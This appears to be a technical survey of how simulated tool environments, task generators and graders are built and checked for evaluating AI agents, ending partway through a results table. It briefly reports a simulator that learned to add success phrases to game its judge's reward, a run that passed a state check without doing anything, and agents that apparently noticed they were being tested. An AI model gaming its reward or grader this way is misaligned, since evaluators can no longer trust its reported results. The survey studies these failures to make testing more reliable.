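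When a test fails, the test agent writes a report that locates the fault and suggests a fix. The coding agent then revises the faulty part, and the cycle repeats until every test passes or the agents reach the revision limit. The pipeline successfully built 92.9% of its environments, using about 223,000 tokens per environment.

EnvFactory's coding prompt also includes rules to prevent faults that a single round of tests could miss. Tools must take the current time from the stored state instead of the computer's clock, so that a test gives the same result whenever it runs. Any random choice must use a fixed seed. A lookup tool must read the stored data rather than return a constant such as 100.

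The prompt assigns format and range checks to the data model, and checks such as whether a room exists to the function that wraps each tool. But the pattern it suggests for clock times accepts both "09:30" and "9:30". A tool that compares times as text, as `create_meeting` does, would reject a meeting from "9:30" to "10:30" because "9" sorts after "1". Tests that used only afternoon meetings would miss this problem.

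*WEFT* adds a contract for each tool before generating the code. The contract specifies how the tool's arguments map to stored fields, what the tool reads and writes, and what it returns. For `create_meeting`, the contract would specify that the tool stores the `room_id` argument in the field of the same name, reads rooms and meetings, writes one row to meetings, and returns the new identifier.

Once the server is running, the pipeline compares its tool names and arguments with the definitions, then makes normal and boundary calls. It checks the result of a query against the stored state. For an update, it inspects the state diff (the list of records that changed) and reads the data back through the tools. After `create_meeting` returns M22, for example, `list_meetings` should include M22. The type of error determines what the pipeline revises:

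| Type of error | Example in the meeting world | Part revised |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The meetings table has no field for the end time | Schema |
| Mapping | The tool stores the room's name where its identifier belongs | Contract |
| Runtime or state access | The tool crashes when a room has no meetings | Server code |

This routing avoids patching the code to compensate for a bad schema, which could leave other tools broken.

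Some defects appear only when agents attempt whole tasks. *WEFT* therefore has another agent examine the failed runs and decide whether the fault lay with the environment, the task, the grader or the agent that attempted the task. The pipeline then repairs the faulty part and runs the tasks again. After three rounds, the share of tool calls that returned an error fell from 1.76% to 0.96%, measured on the same tasks with the same number of runs.

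That is a useful improvement, but the measure is an imperfect guide to correctness. It covers only the runs that the pipeline selected for training, and it counts an error even when the tool correctly rejected a call. It also misses faults that produce no error message, such as a tool double-booking a room.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Xu and colleagues used mainly one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to propose, build and verify their environments, so errors in its code are likely to recur in its tests. For example, it may mistakenly describe a calendar service as letting two meetings share a room, implement that behavior in the code and write a test that checks for it. The environment will then pass because the description, code and test all contain the same error.

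EnvFactory adds to this risk because the model that writes its test scenarios infers how a tool should behave from the tool's code. Suppose the code for `create_meeting` used `<=` and `>=` to detect overlaps, so that a meeting ending at ten clashed with one starting at ten. The model could reasonably conclude that back-to-back bookings are forbidden and write a test that confirms the bug. Such tests are good at finding crashes and contradictions, but they often miss a wrong rule that the code applies consistently.

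The revision step could also reject the one test that found a real bug. When tests fail, the revising model first decides whether the code or the test scenario is at fault, because invented tests often contain errors, such as a reference to a record that doesn't exist. If the model repeats the programmer's mistake, it could blame a correct test instead of the code.

Writing a contract before the code, as in *WEFT*, gives the tests a reference other than the code, although an error in the contract would carry over into both. Using a different model as the tester should help where the two models make different mistakes. Neither approach can reveal behavior that a product's documentation leaves out, so somebody has to call the real tool to discover it.

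### Probing the real tool first

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) built copies of tools from personal and workplace apps, including Instagram, Slack and the office suite Lark. These tools are awkward to test live because each acts on a person's account. The team set up the real servers with test accounts and recorded their behaviour before generating any code.

Human annotators first wrote valid calls for each tool, which the team ran on the real server. A model then altered them to produce invalid calls of four kinds. Applied to `create_meeting`, they would look like this:

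- a wrong type, such as a number for the title
- a missing field, such as no `room_id`
- a value outside the permitted range, such as a start time of 25:00
- a logical conflict, such as an end time before the start.

The team ran these on the real server too. A second model checked that each response was a proper error message and not an unrelated failure, such as a lost connection. The coding model then received the tool's input format, the recorded calls and responses, and a small library for reading and changing the stored data. From these it wrote a Python program that imitated the tool.

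To measure fidelity, Wang, Niu and colleagues took 50 recorded calls to 14 Lark tools, half of which had succeeded and half of which had failed. They reconstructed the state that the real server had been in before each call and loaded it into the copy. Without this step, a copy could fail just because its database lacked the right user. They compared their method with a baseline in which the model wrote the tools from documentation alone:

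| | Documentation only | With probing |
|---|---|---|
| Valid calls that succeeded (of 25) | 12 | 23 |
| Invalid calls that failed (of 25) | 17 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 58.0% | 94.0% |
| F1 | 53.3% | 93.8% |

F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). Precision is the share of the copy's successes that were also successes on the real server, and recall is the share of the real server's successes that the copy reproduced. For the baseline, P is 12/20 and R is 12/25, so F1 is 53.3%.

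That is a poor result, since a copy that accepted every call would have an F1 of 66.7% on this test, and one that accepted or rejected calls at random would average 50% accuracy. The baseline's most common mistake was to reject valid calls, which Wang, Niu and colleagues attribute to constraints the model had invented. An agent tested on such a copy would lose marks for making valid calls. Accepting invalid calls, as the baseline did eight times, is arguably worse because it would hide an agent's mistakes.

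Probing also brought the text of the responses much closer to the original. Their score on METEOR, which measures text similarity from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 to 0.87. The baseline tended to return generic error messages, while the probed copies reproduced Lark's own error codes and nested formats. Agents rely on these details to decide what to try next.

The experiment covers only one product, with fewer than four calls per tool. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 84% to 98% around the 94% accuracy. The description of the experiment also does not rule out that the model saw some of the 50 calls while writing the code, which would make the figure less impressive. Accuracy here covers only whether a call succeeded or failed, so a copy of `create_meeting` that booked the wrong room would still count as a match if the real call had succeeded.

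Real servers sometimes return an error code inside a response whose outer wrapper marks it as successful, so the team had a language model read each full response and decide whether the call had succeeded.

The gap between the two methods is still too large to be due to chance, and it is strong evidence against relying on documentation alone when a test is supposed to represent a specific product. The gap matters less for an invented booking service, which has no original to match, although its tools still have to behave as described.

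### Running published servers on invented data

When testers can run the real software on their own machines, they don't need to write an imitation of it. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes took this approach in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They used popular MCP servers, some unchanged and others adapted to their scenarios. The agents worked with local files and SQLite databases, and with local installations of the code-hosting platform GitLab and the blogging platform Ghost.

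The testers could set timestamps to fit each story, which a live service would not have allowed. They also left in material unrelated to the task, such as other files and the project history in a GitLab project, so the agent had to decide what to open. This mattered for a study of data leakage because an agent that sees only relevant records has little opportunity to take more than it needs.

Reusing published code preserves the original interface and many of its quirks, including error messages that a generator might not produce. But local addresses can reveal the simulation, so the institutes masked domain names and file paths. Some of the agents' behaviour still suggested that they had noticed the simulation.

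This method depends on what software is available to run. An MCP server often just passes requests to a company's own systems, so publishing the server does not make those systems available. GitLab and Ghost can run locally, but the institutes found Slack too difficult to reproduce and connected the agents to a real workspace, where its users could see any message an agent posted.

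## Letting a language model answer the tool calls

In 2023, Ruan, Dong and colleagues built ToolEmu, an early example of model-simulated tools, to look for dangerous agent behaviour, such as sending money to the wrong account, without setting up a sandbox for every risky tool. GPT-4 generated the tools' responses, and a language model also graded the agent's conduct. The benchmark had 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the reported failures they examined would be valid failures in the real world.

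*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) objects that this kind of validation checks only whether the responses are plausible, without comparing them to a real service's responses. Plausibility may be enough when searching for possible dangers, because a developer can investigate each report. But it is a weak basis for scoring an agent, because a plausible response can still be wrong and make the agent fail a task.

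### What happens during one call

Current designs split the work into steps and use ordinary code for some of them. A typical loop looks like this:

```text
state = the scenario's starting facts
for each call from the agent:
    code checks the tool's name, the required arguments and their types
    a model checks the values against the tool's description and the state
    if either check fails, return an error
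    a model writes a response from the schema, the call and the state
    a model updates the state to include the effect of the call
    return the response
```

Suppose the agent in the meeting world tries to book R2 on Tuesday at ten. The arguments have the right types, so the code lets the call through. The state includes meeting M18 in R2 at that hour, so the model should return an error. If the agent then tries R3, the model should return a new identifier, M22, and add the meeting to the state.

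*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used a loop of this sort to simulate 73,883 generated tools. Its simulator keeps the known facts in a block of text called metadata. If a call concerns those facts, the model works out the response from them. Otherwise it invents something realistic that fits the tool's output format. Letting the model invent responses allows one simulator to cover so many tools, but it also makes missing facts ambiguous. If the metadata lists no meetings on Wednesday, there may be none, or the model may not have invented them yet.

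The check on argument values is less reliable than the check on types. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both checks with three helper models. All three accepted every correct call, and the system caught every structural error, such as a missing argument. It caught only 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, such as "Apple Inc." in a field that required the stock symbol AAPL.

### Keeping the state consistent

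The simplest design records the state only in the conversation. MIRAGE gives the model the last 20 exchanges, which suits short tests. In a longer run, the model's input would no longer include a booking made 21 exchanges ago, so the model could offer the same room again.

Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, describe StateGen, a PayPal system with an explicit state manager. One model writes the response rₜ to call aₜ, and another updates the state S:

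rₜ ~ LLM_tool(template, Sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Sₜ = LLM_state(Sₜ₋₁, aₜ, rₜ)

The template describes the tool's behavior to the first model. A fact may enter the state only if the scenario included it from the start or a tool with write permission created it. This rule removes the ambiguity about Wednesday, because a meeting that is not in the state does not exist.

However, the rule is an instruction in a prompt, and a model can fail to follow it. Khedar and colleagues note that the state manager is "still an LLM, not a database", and they expect trouble with updates that change several records. The first model also responds before the state manager updates the records. If the first model wrongly confirms a second booking in R2, the state manager may record it, and later calls will then be answered as if the booking were valid.

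StateGen's main evidence is an average score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding "tool-call hallucination" in 49,331 conversations. This is weak support for the state manager because the criterion covers whether the *agent* invented calls, parameters or results and does not directly measure the simulated tools. A language model gave the scores, and nobody had calibrated it against human ratings. The score fell to 7.93 on a held-out set of customer-management conversations.

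Gecko offers better evidence that a separate record helps. It keeps a short text summary of the state, so "apples in cart: 3" becomes "apples in cart: 2" after the agent removes one. Agents use Gecko to rehearse their calls before making them on real tools. GPT-4o completed 72% of one set of multi-turn tasks after rehearsing with the full system, and 68% when Zhang and colleagues removed the state summary.

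*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), from another PayPal team, uses a tracker that infers a "proxy state" after every tool call. It works from the entire conversation rather than the previous state, so that errors don't accumulate. A mistake in one state can therefore disappear in the next, but the tracker's input grows with each call, and a false statement in an earlier response can still cause errors.

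With the default tracker, the tools made up information in 1.33% of conversations. When Chuang and colleagues changed only the tracker, to the weaker GPT-4o, the rate rose to 3.61%. The tools read from the proxy state, so a poor tracker leads to poor responses. Randomly deleting facts from the scenarios also increased the rate, which suggests that the simulator depends heavily on a thorough description of the starting state.

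A language model counted these hallucinations. In a sample of 50 conversations, it agreed with both human experts 94.7% of the time, but a judge that never reported a hallucination would also score well when hallucinations are rare. In a separate check, people found 92% of 50 intermediate states correct. The tools could still be rated near-perfect with 8% of states wrong, because the definition of a hallucination covers invented information but not an update that the tracker missed.

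Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, rely on recorded calls instead. They had a strong model explore 993 tools on 240 real MCP servers, saved every input and output, and wrote tasks whose answers appeared in the saved outputs. When a test agent makes a call, the simulator searches the recordings for a match. Over 16 evaluations, the agents' 124,765 calls had these outcomes:

| What the simulator did | Share of calls |
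|---|---|
| Replayed the output of an identical call | 33.1% |
| Replayed the output of a call that a model judged equivalent | 18.4% |
| Had a model write a response based on similar calls | 13.8% |
| Returned an error because no recorded call was close enough | 34.7% |

Excluding errors, 78.9% of the responses were byte-for-byte copies of real outputs. These copies accounted for 51.5% of all calls. A copied output can still be the wrong answer if the model wrongly treated two calls as equivalent.

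The errors matter most for testing, because a real server might have answered some of those calls. An agent can fail just because nobody recorded the valid approach it took. Lu and colleagues argue that this is uncommon. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed substantially from the recorded ones, compared with 13.8% in successful runs, so bad calls seem to cause most of the errors. But this comparison is inconclusive, because a wrongly refused call could itself have caused a run to fail.

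Firefly also avoids the problem of changing state. It discarded any server that remembered earlier calls or required a user to log in, so a tool like `create_meeting` would not have qualified.

### How often the responses are right

The best tests compare a simulator's responses with a reference that does not depend on a model's opinion. Castellani and colleagues used 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs. They gave the simulator the same starting facts as the programs and made 161 calls, some of them invalid. The simulator's response matched the program's in 151 cases, or 94%. Most of the ten mismatches occurred because the simulator and the program ran their checks in a different order. For example, the program might check the user's login before the arguments, while the simulator checked the arguments first and so reported a different error.

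The two responses counted as a match if they agreed in substance. For one flight change, the program returned "Cabin change successful. Price difference paid: 1800", and the simulator gave the same outcome and price in different words. The test did not measure whether the simulator would have stored the change correctly.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, did examine this. They took tool calls from EnvScaler's code-backed environments and ran the code to get the true response and the true new state. They then gave seven language models the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code. Each model had to predict the response and list every change to the state. The table gives the median result of the seven models on a set with 100 calls in each row:

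| Changes the call should make | Response exactly right | State exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 100% |
| 1 | 87% | 65% |
| 2 | 88% | 36% |
| 3 | 84% | 27% |
| 5 | 68% | 5% |
| 7 | 67% | 19% |
| 12 | 42% | 6% |

The models were almost perfect on calls that should change nothing and poor on calls that should change several things. Letting them reason before answering did not help much. On the original set of 400 calls, they got the state right for 10% to 23% of state-changing calls without reasoning and 19% to 25% with it. The partial recovery at seven changes comes from repetitive calls, such as one that blocks consecutive dates on a calendar, where a model can repeat the pattern once it has it.

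Some predictions fail only because they must match exactly. A call to verify a one-time password should update five fields, including the time of verification. One model identified all five but gave a time 34 seconds off, so its whole prediction counted as wrong. Such values, which exist only once the code runs, appeared in only about a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes.

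Many of the others would have spoiled a test. Four models rejected a valid set of wildlife observations for reasons that appear nowhere in the code. Three of them called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid, and the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2, called the observations duplicates. In another test, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt showed the task in progress. Models also tended to leave out new records, such as the log entry that should accompany an equipment return.

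The results from *SynthTools* and *EnvSimBench* are compatible because they measure different things. A model can write "Refund processed" without working out every record that a refund should change. For four of the seven models, when a call with three or more changes produced a wrong state, the response was still exactly right at least half the time. The response would give the agent no sign of the error, and a grader that checked the final state could penalize the agent for the simulator's mistake.

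A simulator's accuracy depends heavily on how much information it has about the real tool. Zhang's MIRAGE imitates microservices, small programs that make up a larger application and call one another over a network. Its 110 test scenarios cover three applications, and a scenario passes only if the status codes, the response structure and the values that the calling program reads all match those of the real service. The model passed 93% of scenarios when its prompt included the service's source code, but only 18% when it had just the calling program's code and records of past traffic.

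One payment service in the tests declines any charge above $100, a rule that a model can read in the code but could hardly guess from the traffic. Zhang found that without the source code, using a stronger model helped only slightly. Providing one example of a real response helped much more, raising the share of scenarios with the right structure from 33% to 77%.

Someone testing an agent on another company's product usually has documentation and perhaps a few recorded calls, which is closer to the 18% condition. Before each scenario, MIRAGE also received a list of the upcoming requests, without the answers. This list isn't available when testing an agent because nobody knows in advance what the agent will call.

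Simply replaying recorded traffic passed at most 1% of the same scenarios. This doesn't contradict Firefly's results, because Zhang chose scenarios that the recordings lacked, such as errors and boundary cases, whereas Firefly built its tasks from the recordings.

Another option is to train a model specifically to simulate tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including MCP servers. To test them, the Qwen team had strong agents work on existing benchmarks with real tools. The simulator then received the history of a run up to some point and the agent's next call, and predicted the response. A language model compared the prediction with the real response and scored the prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

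The trained models beat general-purpose ones on this test overall. The smaller trained model's factuality score improved the most during the final stage of training but remained the lowest of its five scores. Some of this weakness is probably unavoidable, because when an agent opens a file for the first time, the history may contain nothing from which to infer the file's contents.

*EnvSimBench* and the Qwen test both give the simulator a correct history or state before every prediction. In actual use, a simulator has to continue from its own earlier responses, and neither test measures how far it would drift from the correct state.

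### How errors add up over a run

An agent may need dozens of calls to finish a task. If each response is right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n responses are right is pⁿ. At the 94% accuracy that Castellani and colleagues measured on the ACEBench tools, this gives:

0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

So only about 29% of runs with 20 calls would be free of simulator errors, compared with 54% of runs with 10 calls and 5% of runs with 50. For 90% of 20-call runs to be free of errors, the simulator would need to answer about 99.5% of calls correctly.

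These results are very sensitive to p. A sample of 161 calls is consistent with a true accuracy of about 89% to 97% per call, so the chance of answering 20 calls all correctly could be from 10% to 54%.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. In the ACEBench comparison, the simulator matched 14 of the 20 tools perfectly, so all ten mismatches came from the other six. With about eight calls per tool, its accuracy on those six was roughly 79%. A 20-call run that used only the 14 good tools might contain no errors, while one that used only the other six would have about a 1% chance of being error-free. With such clustering, more runs are error-free than if errors were independent, and the remaining runs have more errors each. Because the errors are concentrated in a few tools, a benchmark's makers could find those tools and remove them.

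One error can also lead to several more. If the simulator confirms M22 in R3 but fails to store it, a later `search_rooms` will list R3 as free and a later `list_meetings` will omit the meeting. This does not change the 29%, because a run stops being clean at its first error. Accuracy may also fall as the history gets longer, even if every earlier response was right. A test of single calls from a known state would not show this.

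The calculation treats every error as equally serious, but many make no difference to the result. The order of two checks matters only when a call has two faults, and even then the agent may correct both. A meeting's creation time could be 34 seconds off without affecting anyone's booking. But one invented "room unavailable" message can make a simple task impossible.

A better question is how often simulator errors change the verdict on a run, and Gecko's makers measured something close to this. They took GPT-4o's attempts at a set of multi-turn tasks, for which a programmed grader had already established which attempts succeeded. A language model then judged the same attempts, first with responses from the real tools and then with simulated ones:

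| | Real tools | Simulated tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts judged successful | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| Failed attempts judged failed | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Simulation made the judge miss about five more successes in every hundred, a much smaller loss than one might expect from 0.94²⁰. However, the agent made the same calls in both conditions, so the comparison leaves out the harm done when a wrong response misleads the agent.

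Zhang made a more direct check by running eight complete tests of calling programs against both MIRAGE and the real services. Each test had the same pass-or-fail result on both. That is encouraging, but eight tests are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if the two disagreed on 10% of tests, there would be a 43% chance of seeing no disagreements in eight.

### When a model judges its own kind

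Validation is circular when the evidence for a simulator's accuracy comes from a language model that is likely to make the same mistakes. A judge model that shares the simulator's false assumption will approve the resulting response. A similar problem arises when a model tests its own code.

In *EnvSimBench*, four models from four different companies made the same mistake. When a tool call returned some equipment, they all gave it the same new status, which was plausible but appeared nowhere in the tool's code. Using another company's model as the judge might not have caught the error.

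Gecko uses one underlying model to plan the calls, write the simulated responses and judge whether the task is complete. This is meant to ensure that an agent's improvement doesn't come from a stronger model's help, which is a good reason to use a single model. Comparing the model's judgments with those of the benchmark's independent, programmed grader could still reveal mistakes.

Chuang and colleagues first used one model both to run the simulation and to judge the results. They then repeated the comparison with GPT-5 as the simulator and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and again with Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles. The five agents they compared finished in the same order each time, though scores changed by up to 12 percentage points. As an agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell further behind GPT-5 when it was also the simulator and judge, so it gained no advantage from having its own model in those roles.

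The paper concludes that the swaps rule out circular bias from a single family of models. They are good evidence that the ranking of these five agents did not depend on favouritism, but they would not reveal a mistake common to all the models. The 12-point movement also means that an agent's measured completion rate, such as 76%, depends partly on the simulator and the judge.

Filtering with a model raises a related problem. Castellani and colleagues began with 85,447 generated tools and used a language-model judge to remove those that the simulator handled badly, which left the 73,883. The remaining tools could simply be the ones on which the simulator and the judge agree. The team checked the judge on 200 cases that people had verified and 498 with known answers, and it was right in 680 of the 698. But many of the 200 cases contained planted errors, which may be easier to spot than the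 plausible mistakes a simulator makes by itself. The filter hardly changed the average number of arguments per tool, so it did not just discard the complicated ones.

The problem gets worse if a simulator trains on a judge's scores. During Qwen-AgentWorld's training, the simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its responses, which raised its score without making the simulation more accurate. Qwen-AgentWorld countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programmed checks, which these phrases could not influence.

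Liu and colleagues avoid circularity in their main test by taking every correct answer from executed code. They acknowledge some circularity in a later experiment, where they trained a small model to simulate tools and used it to help build new environments. More environments passed the quality filter, 204 compared with 191, but the filter resembled the model's training data.

### When to use a model instead of code

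A model is the better choice when nobody can write the tool as a program, as with web search, or when writing the program would take more work than the test justifies. It also suits a product whose tools are still in development. Chuang and colleagues point out that AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build, whereas a team can describe a planned tool in words and start testing an agent on it much sooner.

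Models are also good at producing rare situations on request. One of Qwen-AgentWorld's prompts describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, where a software installation should download normally and then fail while unpacking. Another can make a search tool return partial results, so the agent has to keep looking. With a simulator, a tester can set up each of these cases by writing a paragraph of instructions instead of programming it.

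Code is better when the score depends on the final state, as it does for most tasks that involve booking, paying for or deleting something. The models in *EnvSimBench* did worst on calls that make such changes, while a database makes them correctly every time if the tool's code is right. Code also makes repeated runs comparable, and it is much faster. MIRAGE takes about 1.5 to 3 seconds per request, which adds 30 to 60 seconds to a run with 20 calls, while a conventional stand-in answers in under a millisecond.

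A test environment can combine the two methods. For airline and shopping tasks, Gecko sent read-only calls to the benchmark's real database and simulated only the calls that would change it, because a model could not have guessed which flights or orders the database contained. This works for rehearsing a plan. It would fail in a full test of the meeting agent, because a simulated `create_meeting` would never reach the database and the next real `list_meetings` would not show M22. A tester who needs to grade the final state should keep the bookings in code and let the model answer calls that change nothing, such as a web search for a restaurant near the office.

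## Creating tasks and grading the final state

A tester with a working database and tools still needs tasks, and each task needs an answer key, which is harder to produce than the task itself. A model that writes tasks using only the agent's own tools will make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent, so its answer keys will be least reliable for the hardest tasks. Some pipelines avoid this by giving the model that writes a task (the generator) more access than the agent that solves it (the solver) has.

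### Why a generator with SQL can set hard tasks

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A generator that wants to know which rooms could hold the budget follow-up on Tuesday at ten needs only one query:

```sql
SELECT room_id FROM rooms r
WHERE capacity >= 3
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM meetings m
                  WHERE m.room_id = r.room_id
                    AND m.start < 'Tue 11:00'
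                    AND m.end > 'Tue 10:00');
```

The answer, R3, is exact and complete. A solver has to piece it together from tool results, which takes a few calls in the small meeting world but far more in a large one. One Tencent Meeting task from Zheng and colleagues' E-Bench involves finding the longest-serving staff in two teams, the earliest hour that week when all four attendees are free, and the smallest suitable room. Hy3, one of the models they tested, made 94 tool calls to complete it.

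They describe the generator's advantage as two gaps. The *information gap* is that the generator can read the whole database, while the solver sees only the request and whatever the tools return. The *tool gap* is that the generator can write code that pages through results, counts them, compares sets and makes many changes in a loop, while the solver has to make every call itself and keep track of the results. In one music task, the solver has to favourite every song that the user has played at least five times and not yet favourited. There are 38 such songs and no tool for adding several at once, so after finding them it has to make 38 separate calls.

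### One task from request to state diff

E-Bench's generator is Claude Opus 4.7. It works on a temporary copy of the database, for a chosen user and one or more skills to test, and follows a four-step loop. In the meeting world, the loop would go like this:

1. **Inspect data.** The generator finds Monday's budget review, M17, and its participants, E4, E9 and E12. It also sees that M18 occupies R2 on Tuesday at ten.
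2. **Decide targets.** It picks those three employees and R3, the only free room with enough seats.
3. **Modify state.** It calls `create_meeting` once and `add_participant` three times.
4. **Summarise intent.** It writes a request that a user might make to get this result.

The pipeline compares the database before and after these changes and stores the state diff as the answer key:

| Table | Change | Expected row |
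|---|---|---|
| meetings | insert | M22, "Budget follow-up", R3, Tue 10:00, Tue 11:00 |
| participants | insert | M22, E4 |
| participants | insert | M22, E9 |
| participants | insert | M22, E12 |

M22 should act as a placeholder here, because a correct run could produce a different identifier.

E-Bench rewrites direct requests such as "Book R3 on Tuesday at ten for E4, E9 and E12", because they would tell the solver everything it is supposed to find out. It keeps the values that a user would choose, such as the title and the time, and replaces each value that came from the database with the rule that produces it. The three identifiers become "everyone who was at Monday's budget review", and R3 becomes "a room".

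Rewriting a request can introduce errors. For example, leaving out "Monday's" might make it refer to a different meeting. Three validator models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1, therefore attempt each task with the same SQL and code access as the generator. E-Bench keeps a task only if at least two of them make changes consistent with the key. It also discards tasks that change nothing, need too many tool calls or are easy for a weak model.

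The finished set has 323 tasks, split almost evenly among a game, a music service and Tencent Meeting. The average task changes 24.9 rows and the largest changes 221. Each task has labels for the skills it needs. For example, 197 tasks require the agent to collect a complete set of hidden data, and 144 depend on an exact limit such as a room's capacity.

### Starting from the tools

Other pipelines choose the tools before the goal. Xu and colleagues, for example, start from sampled chains of tools. To get an answer key, they have agents attempt each request in a sandbox, compare the resulting database changes, and keep the solution that best fulfils the request.

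In *Agent-World*, a model draws a graph of the tools and gives each link a weight of 3 if one tool strictly needs another's output, 2 if it could use that output, and 1 if the two are unrelated. A random walk that favours heavier links then produces a sequence of tool calls. In the meeting world, `add_participant` needs the identifier that `create_meeting` returns, so the walk would often visit them in that order. The pipeline runs the sequence and writes the request from the real results. Longer walks with more low-weight links make harder tasks.

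A sequence can't express "repeat until a room is free" or "if nobody is available, try Wednesday". For tasks like these, *Agent-World* has a model write a request, a Python program that fulfils it and a script that checks the result. *AgentOmnia* uses both approaches and adds optimisation tasks whose solutions a program can verify, such as finding the best possible schedule.

*DIVE* (2026) runs real tools first and derives each question strictly from their output, so the evidence for the answer is always available through the tools. This method is less suited to a request such as "favourite every song I've played five times", because the answer key must include every matching song and the tool results may be incomplete, whereas a generator with SQL can check the whole table.

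### A correct booking that fails

Suppose the user wants the follow-up from 11:00 to 12:00 instead. M18 has finished by then, so R2 and R3 are both free, and both have enough seats. The generator happens to book R2, so the key lists R2. An agent that books R3 has done what the user asked, but exact matching would mark the run as a failure.

The validators might not catch this. Even if each one picked a room at random, at least two would match the key 50% of the time. Models that share a tendency, such as choosing the first room on the list, would agree more often.

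One solution is to make the request more specific. The Tencent Meeting task asks for the smallest room that holds four people and the earliest free hour, which leaves little room for a second answer. It also makes the request longer and more precise than most people would bother to be. The alternative is a check that accepts either room:

```python
def passed(diff):
    new = diff.inserted("meetings")
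    if len(new) != 1 or diff.updated() or diff.deleted():
        return False
    m = new[0]
    invited = {(p.meeting_id, p.employee_id)
               for p in diff.inserted("participants")}
    return (m.title == "Budget follow-up"
            and (m.start, m.end) == ("Tue 11:00", "Tue 12:00")
            and m.room_id in {"R2", "R3"}
            and invited == {(m.meeting_id, e)
                            for e in ("E4", "E9", "E12")})
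```

Someone has to think of the legal alternative outcomes, and the grader itself needs testing. *MAC-Bench* (2026) describes running graders on legal alternatives, which should pass, and on outcomes that should fail.

### Five ways to grade a run

| Method | Evidence | Characteristic mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Exact diff | Every changed record | Fails a valid alternative |
| Per-task assertions | Conditions written for the task | Misses a side effect that nobody listed |
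| Model judge | The transcript | Believes a plausible account |
| Judge aided by code | The transcript and a report on the database | Gives different verdicts on the same run |
| Judge of an inferred state | The transcript and a model's estimate of the state | Inherits errors in the estimate |

**Exact diffs** are good at catching unwanted changes. In one E-Bench run, Hy3 had to star a friend in the game. It first set the field for the friend starring the user, then identified the error and set the correct field, but never cleared the first. It passed seven of eight checks and failed the task, which seems fair because the unwanted change remained in the database.

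A final-state check also lets the agent choose how to complete the task, but it can't detect a wrong statement to the user. If the agent booked R3 and told everyone to go to R2, the diff would show no error. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes 507 business tasks whose graders compare the final database with a correct version, and 30 of the tasks add a rule about the agent's reply. The grader also has to read the right database at the right time. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a constructed run in which the agent changed nothing and still passed the database check.

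**Per-task assertions** can cover the process as well as the result. Banerjee and colleagues use six kinds of check, on the agent's actions, their arguments, their order, the reply, the final state and anything forbidden. If D is the set of checks for a task and each check c gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is their product:

Y = ∏ c, over every c in D

One failed check makes the whole score zero. For the four systems examined this way, grading only the reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In an example of this from *STAGE-Claw* (2026), an agent wrote an excellent briefing on a company's competitors but failed the task because it described the required changes in a file instead of making them with the tools.

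Assertions catch only the problems their author thought to check for. Only 200 of Banerjee and colleagues' 555 tasks check the final state, so an unexpected change could go unnoticed in the rest. Their contracts also list expected actions in 529 tasks, which could penalise an agent that completed the task in another valid way. *AgentMercury* (2026) adds hidden rules for the whole environment to the task's own checks. In the meeting world, a rule against double-booking could apply to every task without each author having to remember it.

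**Model judges** can recognise a valid solution that nobody anticipated, but a judge that reads only the transcript has no independent evidence of what changed. In Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues therefore combine a model judge with a program that compares the databases before and after the run and reports the relevant changes. GPT-5 reads this report and the transcript, then chooses one of four verdicts: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error.

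Two cases show the benefit of checking both the database and the transcript. In one, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to it. The calls succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the program found that the intended event hadn't changed. In the other, the agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. Code alone would have failed the run, but the judge passed it because the transcript showed that the request had succeeded without needing a further change. Because the judge may overrule the database check, it can correct for a faulty environment, but it may also pass a run in which the agent failed.

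Wang and colleagues also had three models each judge 100 runs five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same pass-or-fail verdict all five times for 90.8% of runs, compared with 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for Qwen3.5. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can repeat the same mistake. Their other evidence is indirect: agents trained with the combined grader did at least as well on every outside benchmark as those trained with a code-only or judge-only grader.

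**Judging an inferred state** avoids the need for a database. In Chuang and colleagues' simulated PayPal environment, a judge compares the transcript and a model's estimate of the final state with the expected outcome. They say the judge agrees with people more than 90% of the time, but their appendix gives 82.7% for the most important verdict, whether the agent completed the task. They define this figure as the share of 50 conversations on which two experts and the judge all agreed. No whole number out of 50 gives 82.7%, but 124 out of 150 does, so the figure may be an average over the three pairs of raters.

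For a tester who controls the database, I expect the best default is to use assertions on the state diff, including one that forbids unlisted changes. Comparing against an exact diff works when the request has only one correct result, and a judge is most useful for grading the wording of the reply.

### E-Bench's results

Zheng and colleagues ran 11 models on all 323 tasks, three times each. An attempt succeeded only if the final diff matched the key exactly. The figures date from mid-2026 and describe that generation of models:

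| Model | Average success | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Average with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
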